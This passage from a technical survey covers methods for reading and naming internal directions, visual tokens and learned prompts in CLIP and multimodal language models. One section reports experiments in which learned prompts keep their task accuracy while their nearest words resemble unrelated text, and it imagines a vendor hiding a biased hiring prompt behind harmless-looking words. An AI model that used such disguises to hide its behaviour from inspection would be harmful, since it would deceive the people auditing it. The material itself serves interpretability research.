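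This is the singular value decomposition. Each term measures how much of the direction u<sub>i</sub> a patch contains, multiplies that amount by σ<sub>i</sub>, and outputs the result along the direction v<sub>i</sub>. Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such terms, so the last four layers have 4,096. The researchers map each v<sub>i</sub> into the shared space with the encoder's own final steps, centre it to reduce the modality gap, and look for words to name it.

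They found that the nearest words alone were often incomplete. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the list contains only "apple" and "red", a ranking may return either and miss the combination. They therefore describe each direction as a sum of a few concepts, as SpLiCE does, but choose the concepts one at a time. The first is the nearest. After that, the program subtracts what the chosen concepts w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>n</sub> already explain and picks the candidate w with the highest

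score(w) = [leftover · w + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> (w · w<sub>j</sub>)] / n

The first part favours concepts that explain what is left, and the second favours concepts similar to those already chosen. With λ = 0.3 and five concepts per direction, the concepts chosen for one direction were "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". For another, they were "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california".

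Gentile and colleagues compared this combined score with two simpler methods on the last layer. Using the nearest words gave a coherent list but reconstructed the direction poorly, and adding more words hardly helped. Choosing concepts only by how much of the direction they explain gave the best reconstruction but a jumbled list. The combined score came close to the best on both counts. A language model judged coherence. Some of the combined score's coherence is built in, because the score rewards similar concepts.

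*From Weights to Concepts* compares four lists, from 3,498 image descriptions to the 1.35 million entries of ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. The longest list gave the best reconstructions with every method. SpLiCE's pruned list of 15,000 concepts no longer distinguished "cherry red" from "scarlet red", for example. Some of the gain is probably due to chance, because by the formula for random directions, a meaningless vector's best match score rises from 0.146 with the shortest list to 0.192 with the longest.

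A singular vector is defined only up to its sign, so u<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>i</sub> can both be negated without changing the term. When a patch has a negative component along u<sub>i</sub>, the head writes along −v<sub>i</sub>, whose nearest words are different from those of v<sub>i</sub>. A name for v<sub>i</sub> therefore describes only one of the two directions in which the term can write.

### Training a model whose features have names

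In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) avoided the separate autoencoder by changing CLIP itself. They lengthened the output vectors of a ViT-L/14 model from 768 numbers to 55,296 and applied ReLU so that no entry could be negative. They left the rest of the training almost unchanged. The output vectors were sparse even without a sparsity penalty. In one version, about 260 entries (0.47%) were active for a typical input. That model classified images about as accurately as an ordinary one but was worse at finding the right image for a caption (41.8% against 45.5%).

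Each entry of a vector is a feature, named after whichever of 98,619 words activates it most. This is equivalent to the nearest-word rule because, when a text vector has length 1, its i-th entry is its cosine with the i-th axis of the space, so the word with the largest entry is the word nearest to that axis. Because training compares pictures with texts directly, most features respond to both, unlike the features of the autoencoders that Kaushik and colleagues describe.

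For most features, the top words and top pictures matched. One feature responded to "David Beckham" and to pictures of the footballer. Another responded to British money, buildings and food, but its top words were mostly the names of British cities. Someone who saw only the words would have thought the feature was about places.

The names also changed during training. One feature's name went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham", and another's from eye makeup to conjunctivitis. A name that fits one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

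The method doesn't help with a vector from an existing CLIP model. Qin and colleagues note that findings from their sparse models do not transfer directly to ordinary ones.

### Checking a name

The quickest check is to look at the pictures that activate the direction most strongly. This catches misleading names like "prague", because a person would see that the pictures show bridges. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) derives a benchmark from a large user study so that automatic scores of a feature's consistency would agree with people's judgment.

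The pictures that activate a feature most strongly can still mislead, because they leave out weaker activations. In *Discover-then-Name*, a feature named "plane" was also active for an airport terminal, probably because CLIP associates the two. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature named "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur, and the same pictures would fit both. To tell these apart, they crop each picture twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compare where the feature is active in the area the crops share. A feature tied to local detail such as fur stays in place, while one that depends on the whole scene tends to move.

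A stricter check tests whether the name predicts activations on images that were not used to choose it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes such a check for autoencoder features that respond to image patches. A feature gets the name of a labelled MS-COCO category only if that category covers at least half of the feature's total activation on one set of images, and keeps the name only if the same is true on a second set. More than nine in ten of the sampled features got no name in any setting. Few features lost their names on the second set, so most of the unnamed features had not matched any category on the first.

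Prediction can also fail when a feature stays inactive for pictures that its name covers. Gentile and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a general feature may not respond when a more specific one responds instead. For example, a "dog" feature might stay inactive for terriers.

Neither check shows whether the model uses the direction as its name suggests. Testing that requires changing the direction and observing the result. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women in celebrity photographs, then raised the strength of individual features. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the classifier's answers towards "male", and raising "blonde" moved them towards "female". *Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing a feature for blondeness improved gender classification on the same collection.

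Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, is a harder test. Some of its land birds appear in front of water and some of its water birds on land, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes. If the names are right, removing the directions named after backgrounds should reduce these mistakes. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the worst group is the combination of bird type and background with the lowest accuracy.

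| Model and change | All pictures | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on named features (*Discover-then-Name*) | 82.8 | 57.5 |
| Only features named after birds kept | 89.4 | 71.3 |
| Only features named after birds removed | 60.8 | 28.5 |
| OpenCLIP, unchanged (Gentile and colleagues) | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Background heads removed, chosen with TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background singular vectors removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |
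| The same number of random singular vectors removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |

In the first experiment, the researchers used only the names of ten features to sort them into birds, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and other things, such as "forest" and "canoeing". In the second, a language model rated how closely the words for each singular vector related to backgrounds or locations. Both edits helped and the random removal did not, so the names carried information about what the directions do. But the test needs only roughly correct names, since a feature named "gull" that responded to all seabirds would still have been sorted correctly as a bird.

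Changing many directions at once can damage the model and make the result harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues connected their sparse encoder to a language model, switched off the features most associated with a picture's true subject, and switched on those for another subject chosen at random. The model's answers moved towards the new subject. But when the researchers strongly raised more than one or two features, the model increasingly gave abnormally long answers instead.

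Gentile and colleagues also used names to look for unsafe content. A language model picked out the singular vectors whose words related to categories such as violence and sexual content, and the researchers removed or reversed those vectors. They then tested whether the edited model returned the safe counterpart of an unsafe query among its top ten results.

| Model | Unsafe text query | Unsafe image query |
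|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unchanged | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| With the named vectors removed or reversed | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| Safe-CLIP, trained for this purpose | 46.3% | 62.3% |

The edit had almost no effect, although the same procedure had worked well for backgrounds. The names may not have identified the important directions, or the unsafe content may pass through parts of the encoder that the researchers did not edit.

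## Reading image tokens inside multimodal language models

A multimodal language model, such as a chatbot that answers questions about photographs, produces hundreds of hidden vectors for each picture. Researchers can look for the words nearest to each vector, as they can with a direction in CLIP. CLIP's shared space has one obvious set of word vectors to compare against, but a language model has several. Depending on the set they chose, researchers have concluded that only a small minority of the image vectors correspond to sensible words, or that most do.

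### How a picture enters a language model

A language model receives a picture as visual tokens, one for each patch, which sit in the input sequence alongside the word vectors of the question. In LLaVA 1.5, an open model that many of the experiments below use, a projector turns the output of CLIP's ViT-L/14 into 576 visual tokens per picture.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write out what happens next. Each layer ℓ updates the vector at position i by adding two terms:

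h<sub>i</sub><sup>(ℓ)</sup> = h<sub>i</sub><sup>(ℓ−1)</sup> + a<sub>i</sub><sup>(ℓ)</sup> + f<sub>i</sub><sup>(ℓ)</sup>

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and f comes from a small network that works on each position separately. A visual token therefore has a new vector at every layer, starting with the projector's output at layer 0, and a researcher can try to read any of these vectors.

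Attention draws only on earlier positions, and most models place the image before the question. As *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, the visual tokens therefore contain only information from the image, whatever the user asks.

Training does not directly push visual tokens to resemble words. A language model learns to predict the next word from each word's vector, but LLaVA is not trained to predict what follows an image patch. Any resemblance is a by-product, like the closeness between texts in CLIP.

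### Three sets of comparison vectors

Krojer and colleagues show that three reading methods share the same steps. Each scores the hidden vector h against a list of reference vectors, keeps the few with the highest scores, and returns the texts that belong to them. The methods differ in which reference vectors they use and how they compute the score.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, uses the output table. This is the matrix W<sub>U</sub> with which the model turns its last layer's vector into probabilities for the next word. The lens applies it early:

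probabilities = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to visual tokens, as did *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024).

EmbedLens, the method of Fan and colleagues, uses the input word table, whose row e<sub>j</sub> is the vector for token j before any processing:

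score of token j = cos(h, e<sub>j</sub>)

LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, uses the vectors that the language model computes for words inside sentences:

score of word t in sentence j = cos(h, r<sub>j,t</sub><sup>(m)</sup>)

The vector r<sub>j,t</sub><sup>(m)</sup> is layer m's output for that word after processing the sentence up to it. To build the collection, the researchers ran 2.99 million picture captions through the language model and stored vectors from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary token in each layer. Unlike the input table, this collection can hold several vectors for the same word, each from a different caption. The lens returns the word with its caption. For a patch of a church tower, for example, it returned "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

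The preparation took about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes of storage per language model. The other two methods need only tables that the model already contains.

### What each study counted as interpretable

Neo and colleagues used 170 photographs with a large labelled object and checked, for each patch of the object, whether the logit lens's top token was the object's category. This was true of 23.7% of the patches in LLaVA 1.5 and 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. Both figures are for the best layer, which in LLaVA was on average about layer 26 of 33. The test would also count some good answers as failures. For example, on a patch of a patterned sweater, the lens returned "diam" and "cross", which describe the pattern.

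Fan and colleagues counted a match if the label appeared anywhere among the five nearest tokens. For visual tokens inside an object's bounding box in LLaVA, EmbedLens found the label for about 2% of tokens at the input and about 10% after the seventh layer. Bounding boxes include some background, which lowers both numbers.

In another test, they counted a label as found if any visual token in the picture had it among its five nearest words. On this measure, EmbedLens beat the logit lens in the early and middle layers of several models. However, the test is easy to pass. A picture with 576 tokens gives 2,880 words, and if these were drawn at random from LLaVA's vocabulary of 32,000, a given label would appear about 9% of the time.

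Krojer and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, to judge whether each visual token was interpretable. GPT-5 was given the picture with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, along with the top five words from one method. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, described a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the picture. The researchers checked 1,020 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68.

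The criteria differ so much that the percentages from the three studies can be used to compare methods only within a single study.

### The shares by method and layer

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models. They built nine by connecting three language models (OLMo, Llama 3 and Qwen2) to three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), training only the projector. The other six were existing models of various sizes. The averages in the table cover all 15 models, and the figures by layer come from the nine they built.

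| Method | Average | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 24% | under 25% | 60–80% with OLMo, still low in three other models |
| Input word table | 32% | 34–62% with OLMo, under 20% with Qwen2 | similar to early layers |
| LatentLens | 68% | 60–85% in almost all models | 60–85%, but about 53% at the last layer in some OLMo models |

Someone who used only the logit lens on early layers would conclude that visual tokens were mostly meaningless, although LatentLens finds related words for most of them. Across the six existing models, the average share of visual tokens for which LatentLens found related words ranged from 86% in Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% in two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

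The researchers also tried to improve the logit lens with the tuned lens, which learns a small correction for each layer and applies it before the output table. On OLMo with CLIP, the average fell from 34.3% to 25.2%, while LatentLens reached 72.3%. *VisLens* (2026) reports more useful results from a tuned lens. In one example, a model wrongly answered that no person was present, but the lens produced "pants", "shorts", "trousers" and "black" from early tokens in the relevant region. This shows that a tuned lens can work on some patches, though one example can't establish how often it does.

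LatentLens's lead over the other methods is large, but its 68% score probably overstates how much an outsider would learn. About 16% of the words that GPT-5 accepted named something elsewhere in the picture, and 19% named related ideas. The score's baseline is also above zero, since GPT-5 called about 12% of the tokens interpretable after 100 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing.

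The baseline score is higher for generic words, which fit almost any photograph. Krojer and colleagues trained one model only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. It still scored about 38%, and the accepted words were the same few, such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

Comparing names with random words helps show when a match has been judged too generously. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) used a captioning model's output table to name directions learned inside the model, then used CLIP to score how well the names fitted new pictures. For pictures of dogs, the names scored 0.61, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for captions written by people.

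The candidate lists also differ. LatentLens draws on picture captions, while the two tables contain every token in the vocabulary, including punctuation, word fragments and pieces of code. Some of LatentLens's lead may come from its better word list. Testing this would require limiting all three methods to the same words. The collection's size matters less than its content, since a random 1% of it still gave 67% in a test on three models, compared with 72% for the full collection.

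A token's nearest words also depend on chance in training. When the researchers retrained the projector with a different random seed, an average of only 2.5 of a token's five nearest words stayed the same. The new words had similar meanings, so their general subject is more reliable than any particular word.

### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Some visual tokens in LLaVA have no sensible neighbours because they are almost the same for every picture. Fan and colleagues grouped tokens at the input if their cosine similarity with a chosen token was at least 0.9, then compared the groups across 10,000 photographs.

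Sink tokens barely vary between images. One group comes from tokens with unusually long vectors in CLIP's last layer. Across 1,000 pictures, this group's centres had cosines above 0.99 with each other, and the nearest entry in the input table was "igh". For another group, which attracts a large share of the language model's attention, the nearest entry was "jav". These labels don't describe the pictures, but they are useful for tracking the groups from layer to layer.

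Dead tokens make up about 30% of the total. They are also nearly identical across pictures, and text positions give them little attention. Their neighbours are punctuation and word fragments. The remaining 60% or so are alive tokens, which lie closer to the word vectors and carry information about the particular picture.

Fan and colleagues checked the grouping by deleting tokens at the input and measuring LLaVA's scores on answering questions, reading text, locating objects and resisting false suggestions.

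| Tokens deleted | Average score | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| All sink tokens | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| All dead tokens | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| As many alive tokens, chosen at random | 50.1 | 48.5 |

The model did slightly better without the dead tokens, which supports interpreting them as dead. This result also contradicts a common belief that tokens with unusually long vectors store a summary of the whole picture.

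An alive token can hold several facts. The researchers drew objects small enough to fit in one patch and asked LLaVA about them. It recognised only six objects, but for five of these it also gave the right colour and number. A nearest-word list that returned only "bus" would leave out the colour and number.

The neighbours also helped rule out possible sources of an answer. In one picture, LLaVA correctly called a green digit "9" green, although EmbedLens found nothing related to green in the digit's token at any layer. When the researchers recoloured the digit blue, the model still answered "green". Its answer changed only when they changed the surrounding colour.

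Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, so the 60% figure applies to LLaVA 1.5 and perhaps to models that share its CLIP encoder.

### The neighbours of the word vectors themselves

The input table is a natural choice for reading visual tokens because the projector's outputs enter the model at the same point as the table's rows. But the rows may be poorly organised by meaning. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026), a study of the modality gap inside these models, looked up the 20 nearest rows for words such as "car", "philosophy", "ocean" and "running".

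In PaliGemma-3B, the nearest rows were spelling variants of the same word, followed by noise such as "pz", "pq" and "rag" with nearly identical cosines. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the variants included versions of the word in other languages and scripts, and "galaxy" was close to "samsung". Only the larger PaliGemma2-10B placed "vehicle" and "automobile" near "car", and similarly spelled words such as "cat" and "bar" followed soon after.

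In the input tables of the two smaller models, closeness reflects meaning only at very short range. A visual token very close to "car" would still be readable, because "Car" and "cars" mean nearly the same thing, but one somewhat farther away would not, because the other rows around "car" have little to do with vehicles.

Shanbhag and colleagues also found coherent neighbours for image patches at layer 0 of the PaliGemma models, where the neighbours of a blueberry patch were other fruit patches. They conclude that visual tokens are already rich in meaning when they enter the language model, while word vectors acquire it gradually. The comparison is uneven because they compared words with the whole vocabulary but patches with others from the same picture, where neighbouring patches often show the same thing. They also chose the example patches by hand.

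Inserting vectors from early layers of PaliGemma-3B into its last three layers changed the model's output probabilities far less for image tokens than for text tokens. The KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes, was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. The small effect for image tokens fits the idea that they hardly change as they pass through the model, but it would also occur if the last layers hardly used them. More direct evidence is that an image token's vectors in successive layers still had a cosine similarity of about 0.91 around layer 14.

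In another experiment, the researchers replaced eight visual tokens with the caption words nearest to them, and the model's attention to those positions increased. They attribute the increase to words needing more processing. But Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens have much longer vectors than words, often ten or more times as long, so the replacement probably changed the length as well as the type of vector. Attention is also only an indirect sign of how the model interprets a token.

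### Why the comparison vectors can decide the answer

In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the same visual token can get three different readings. The token is h = (0.6, 0.8), and all the vectors have length 1, so a dot product equals a cosine.

| Reference vectors | "tower" | Best rival | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input table | (1, 0), score 0.60 | "igh" (0, 1), score 0.80 | "igh" |
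| Output table | (0.8, −0.6), score 0.00 | "clock" (0, 1), score 0.80 | "clock" |
| Words in captions | (0.8, 0.6), score 0.96 | "clock" (−0.6, 0.8), score 0.28 | "tower" |

In real models, the vector for "tower" differs between these sets because a language model changes its word vectors greatly. Krojer and colleagues found that by the fourth layer, a word's vector often has a cosine similarity below 0.4 with its starting vector, while visual tokens often stay above 0.8 through the middle layers.

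The researchers also searched for each visual token's nearest caption words across all layers. Visual tokens at the input mostly matched word vectors from the middle of the network, such as layer 8 in OLMo with SigLIP and layer 16 in Qwen2 with SigLIP. The researchers call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and they found it in all six existing models too. Comparing a visual token with the input table therefore uses word vectors from the wrong stage of processing.

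Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by retraining LLaVA so that visual tokens skipped the early layers and entered at layer 5. The average score rose slightly, from 52.7 to 53.3, but fell to 51.3 when the tokens entered at layer 10.

The output table has a different bias, because it is meant to predict the next word. For one token in a picture containing written text, LatentLens returned "couch", the word on the patch, while the logit lens returned "potato", completing the phrase. *When Language Overwrites Vision* gives an example of interference from grammar.

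*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that the logit lens decoded many image patches in late layers as commas, "a" or "in". Removing a component that text vectors share changed the output for the same patches to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". This step resembles centring in CLIP's space, and its effect suggests that a vector may encode something meaningful even if its nearest words at first seem meaningless.

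Chance levels also differ between the reference sets. For OLMo with CLIP, the cosines with the input table were about 0.07 to 0.15. The formula for random directions gives 0.07 for a vocabulary of 50,000 in 4,096 dimensions, so the weakest cosines were no higher than chance, even though many of the nearest words made sense.

A newer method uses the model's own components to make the comparison. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, looked for attention heads that copy written words out of pictures. They put random words on photographs, asked models to transcribe them, and scored each head by how strongly its output favoured the right word. When they replaced the outputs of the top-scoring 10% of heads with their averages, the models could no longer transcribe the words.

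These heads also work on patches without writing. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced "feathers". They then added up the heads' weights into one matrix:

L = Σ<sub>heads</sub> W<sub>O</sub> W<sub>V</sub>

For each head, W<sub>V</sub> extracts information from a position and W<sub>O</sub> writes it into the model's main vector. Applying the logit lens to Lh instead of h gave readable words from layer 0, where the plain logit lens gave mostly noise. When scored by the same kind of judge, the method matched LatentLens on most models and beat it by 40.5 points on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, one of the models where LatentLens did badly. A low share for LatentLens can therefore also result from a failure of the lens.

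### Testing a reading by intervention

A word can describe a token correctly even if the model never uses that information. Krojer and colleagues say they do not know whether the information LatentLens reads from tokens influences a model's output. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable tokens and comparing the captions, but considered the results too preliminary to report. One reason for caution is that their models with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, had tokens about as interpretable as the others but wrote much worse captions, scoring about 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8.

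In LLaVA 1.5, Neo and colleagues tested whether the information about an object is stored in the image patches that show it. They replaced chosen visual tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 other pictures, and counted how many correct identifications became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the picture | "Is there a …?" | Question about the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
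| Object's patches | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object's patches and adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Most influential by gradient | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The random control shows that the damage comes from losing particular tokens. But removing only the object's patches left most identifications intact, so neighbouring tokens also carry information about the object. The researchers kept only pictures in which hiding the object with noise made the model fail, which excludes objects that the model could identify from the scene alone. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same dependence on object tokens in three models, and finds it stronger for locating objects than for classifying them.

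Replacing image tokens can show that a logit lens reading is misleading. In a picture of apples, the logit lens decoded background patches as numbers, which suggested that those tokens stored the count. Replacing the tokens did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so they probably came from the language model's own processing.

Image tokens whose nearest words are uninformative can still carry information the model uses. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) exchanged the visual tokens of a left and a right square between two runs of a model. Exchanging the squares alone did not reliably change which one the model treated as the left, but also exchanging the strips of background around them did. Part of the information about order was therefore in patches that a nearest-word reading would label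 as plain background.

Deleting a token can show that it affects the model's answer, but not that its nearest word describes it correctly. To test the word, a researcher has to change the token's meaning and predict the new answer. Feucht and colleagues did this by using their matrix to remove one concept from the visual tokens of a Qwen3-VL model and add another. The model then described an ant as an iPod resting on a plant stem. This strongly supports the readings that the edit relied on, but the demonstration covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

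Nobody has published the equivalent test for LatentLens. Researchers would take patches that LatentLens labels "clocks", move their vectors towards the stored vectors for "windows", and ask the model to describe the picture. An equally large change in a random direction would serve as a control, since any large change can alter a caption. The edit should cover adjacent patches too, because experiments by Neo and colleagues suggest that the model could otherwise recover the clock from them.

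## Learned prompts whose nearest words mislead

Researchers choose the task a learned prompt is trained for, so they know what the prompt does before they try to read it. They usually read it by replacing each vector with the word whose token vector is closest. If closeness reflected the prompt's effect, the resulting text should relate to the task.

### Prompts trained to resemble an unrelated text

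Khashabi and colleagues, in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out to separate the two. They used GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and kept its weights fixed. They put a learned prompt in front of each input and trained only the prompt, on five text classification tasks. For each prompt they also chose a text that it should resemble, and added a distance penalty to the training objective:

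loss = task loss + γ · (1/L) Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖p<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>i</sub>‖²

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the i-th vector of the prompt, e<sub>i</sub> is the token vector of the i-th token in the chosen text, and L is the number of tokens. A larger γ keeps the prompt closer to the text but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Most experiments used γ = 0.01.

The 62 chosen texts were unrelated to the tasks. Thirty-two were instructions for other tasks, and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large text collection. The researchers read each trained prompt by taking, at every position, the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with the prompt's vector. They compared the resulting text with the chosen text using an F1 score for word overlap, which is 100% when the two contain the same words. The table gives averages over all the texts and three random seeds.

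| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question calls for (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

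On the first four tasks, the prompts lost at most 2% of their accuracy in relative terms. On TREC, the only task with an overlap below 94%, they lost 2.3%. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, but its nearest words formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The nearest words of a prompt for grading film reviews formed a line of computer code.

Prompts trained to resemble a correct description of their task lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, about the same as the prompts that resembled unrelated texts.

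When a prompt's nearest words didn't fully match the chosen sentence, the mismatched words sometimes hinted at the real task. In the published examples, a film-review prompt had "terrible" where the chosen sentence had "passive", and "Category" and "Messi" appeared in prompts for news topics. Someone who didn't know the task might learn more about it from the mismatched words than from the others, though this pattern rests on a few cases.

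Very short prompts were harder to disguise. With four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was nearly complete. The disguise reduced performance less in larger models, by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest.

The experiment shows that misleading prompts exist close to almost any text. It doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them, because each search began at the chosen text's own token vectors and the penalty kept it nearby. The experiment also used GPT-2, a text-only model, and compared prompts with token vectors, so it did not test the text vectors in CLIP's shared space.

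Someone could use misleading nearest words to hide what a learned prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a learned prompt for ranking job applicants. The company shows customers the prompt's harmless nearest words, but the prompt puts a minority group at a disadvantage. Customers who tried a few examples might not notice.

### Why a prompt near one text can do something else

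Reading a vector by its nearest word gives every vector in a region the same word. Suppose the vocabulary has only "sheep" at (1, 0) and "film" at (0, 1). Every vector whose first entry is larger than its second has "sheep" as its nearest word, including (1, 0.1), (0.6, 0.5) and (3, −2). The network receives the actual numbers, so it can respond differently to each vector.

Reading a prompt by its nearest words discards most of its information. In GPT-2 Large, a prompt of 14 vectors contains 14 × 1,280 = 17,920 adjustable numbers. The reading keeps only one choice out of 50,257 tokens per position, about 16 bits each and 219 bits in total. Training can therefore adjust thousands of numbers without changing any of the nearest words. A deep network can turn small adjustments into large changes in its output, which would explain why the larger models lost less accuracy.

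The same reasoning should apply to learned prompts for CLIP, whose text encoder is also a deep network. The evidence from text-image models comes from prompts that researchers trained in the ordinary way, without choosing the nearest words in advance.

### The nearest words of CLIP's learned prompts

Zhou and colleagues searched CLIP's vocabulary for the words nearest to each vector learned by their prompt-learning method, CoOp. A few seemed relevant, such as "enjoyed" for food photographs and "fluffy" and "paw" for pets. But the words nearest to the first four vectors of the pet prompt were, in order, "tosc", "judge", "fluffy" and "cart". The researchers drew no firm conclusion because a vector's meaning may not match its nearest words.

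*PRE* (2023), a related method, gave similar results. For flower photographs, the words nearest to its four vectors were "bag", "paint", "pup" and "pray".

The choice of distance may account for some of the nonsense. Zhou and colleagues used Euclidean distance, which depends on the lengths of vectors as well as their directions. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, compared it with cosine similarity for the token "apple":

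| Rank | Nearest by Euclidean distance | Nearest by cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an invisible formatting character | apples |
| 2 | altrin | fruit |
| 3 | lestwe | peach |
| 4 | heartnews | pear |
| 5 | samanthaprabhu | egg |

Even the sensible words in CoOp's lists may be there by chance. CoOp's vectors start at random with a length of about 0.45, and Kim and colleagues put the typical length of a real token vector at about 0.4. By the formula for random directions, the best of 49,152 tokens would have a cosine of about 0.21 with a random vector of 512 numbers. The distance between them would be

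√(0.45² + 0.4² − 2 × 0.45 × 0.4 × 0.21) ≈ 0.54

One learned vector was 0.53 from its nearest word, "enjoyed", which is about as far as an untrained vector would be. Another was 1.61 from its nearest word, "fluffy". Two token vectors of length 0.4 can be at most 0.8 apart, so this second vector was about twice as far from its nearest word as two typical words can be from each other. These estimates are rough, because real token vectors don't point in random directions and Kim and colleagues studied a different CLIP encoder.

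The starting point of training also affects which words are nearest. When Zhou and colleagues started from the token vectors for "a photo of a", those words mostly remained the nearest ones after training. Prompts of the same length that started from random vectors reached the same average accuracy of 72.65%, so the nearest words in the first group mainly reflect where training began.

### Tests from 2026

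A newer model shows the same dependence on the starting point. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts Qwen3-VL-8B, a multimodal language model, to find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs, using ten labelled images per collection. The method inserts one to three learned vectors between the image and the question, each starting as the token vector of a single space.

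The model's average detection score rose from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100, but the nearest text tokens stayed close to those at the start. Looking up the nearest words would therefore give much the same tokens for a prompt that helps with aerial photographs as for one that helps with sports scenes.

Image patches were more informative when the researchers left the object's name out of the question. The learned vectors' nearest patches then showed that object, but the vectors no longer lined up with patches of the object when the question included its name. So what the neighbours reveal depends on the candidates and on the information already in the rest of the prompt.

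Kamiya and colleagues looked at the text encoder's output instead of its input. They trained CoOp prompts on 11 image collections and used SpLiCE to write each category's text vector, before and after training, as a weighted sum of words. On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words were still in the top ten after training, while 6.8 had fallen below rank 100.

The change was largest for satellite images, where accuracy rose by 60.3 percentage points. As the classifier improved, the nearest words for the category "Annual Crop Land" became less apt. "Farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, and "defend" and "baseman" entered it. Other categories kept some good words, such as "fiat" and "convertible" for a Fiat convertible.

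Across the 11 collections, the words tended to change more when accuracy improved more, with a correlation of 0.64. This correlation depends partly on the satellite images, which are an extreme case. Some of the change in words may also come from SpLiCE, because words with similar vectors can replace each other in the sum and the word list has few terms for satellite images. Reproducing a learned prompt's vector with a cosine of 0.98 took about 450 words, so the top ten words leave out much of it.

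### Tokens learned from pictures

Image generators offer a more direct test, because anyone can see what a learned vector makes the generator draw. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced textual inversion, which learns a vector for a new token from a few pictures of something, such as a particular teapot. Training adjusts only that vector until the generator reproduces the pictures. The user can then put the token in a sentence like any other word.

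Perera, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models*, learned a token for Stable Diffusion from a set of teapot pictures. The token captured the teapot's structure and texture, but its vector had low cosine similarity to the vectors for words that could describe a teapot, such as "black", "blue" and "ceramic". It was also more than 50 times as long as the average vector for such words.

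The token's effect even differed between tasks. The vector could generate the teapot, but its accuracy at distinguishing pictures of that teapot from pictures of other teapots was 50%, the same as guessing.

Kim and colleagues ran what amounts to a clean test of whether neighbours determine the effect. Their textual-inversion tokens often had lengths above 20, so they shrank them to the average length of real token vectors. Shrinking a vector doesn't change its nearest words by cosine similarity. The generated images still changed a great deal:

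| Token | Similarity to the subject | Match with the prompt's text |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | 0.561 | 0.292 |
| Shrunk to normal length | 0.243 | 0.466 |

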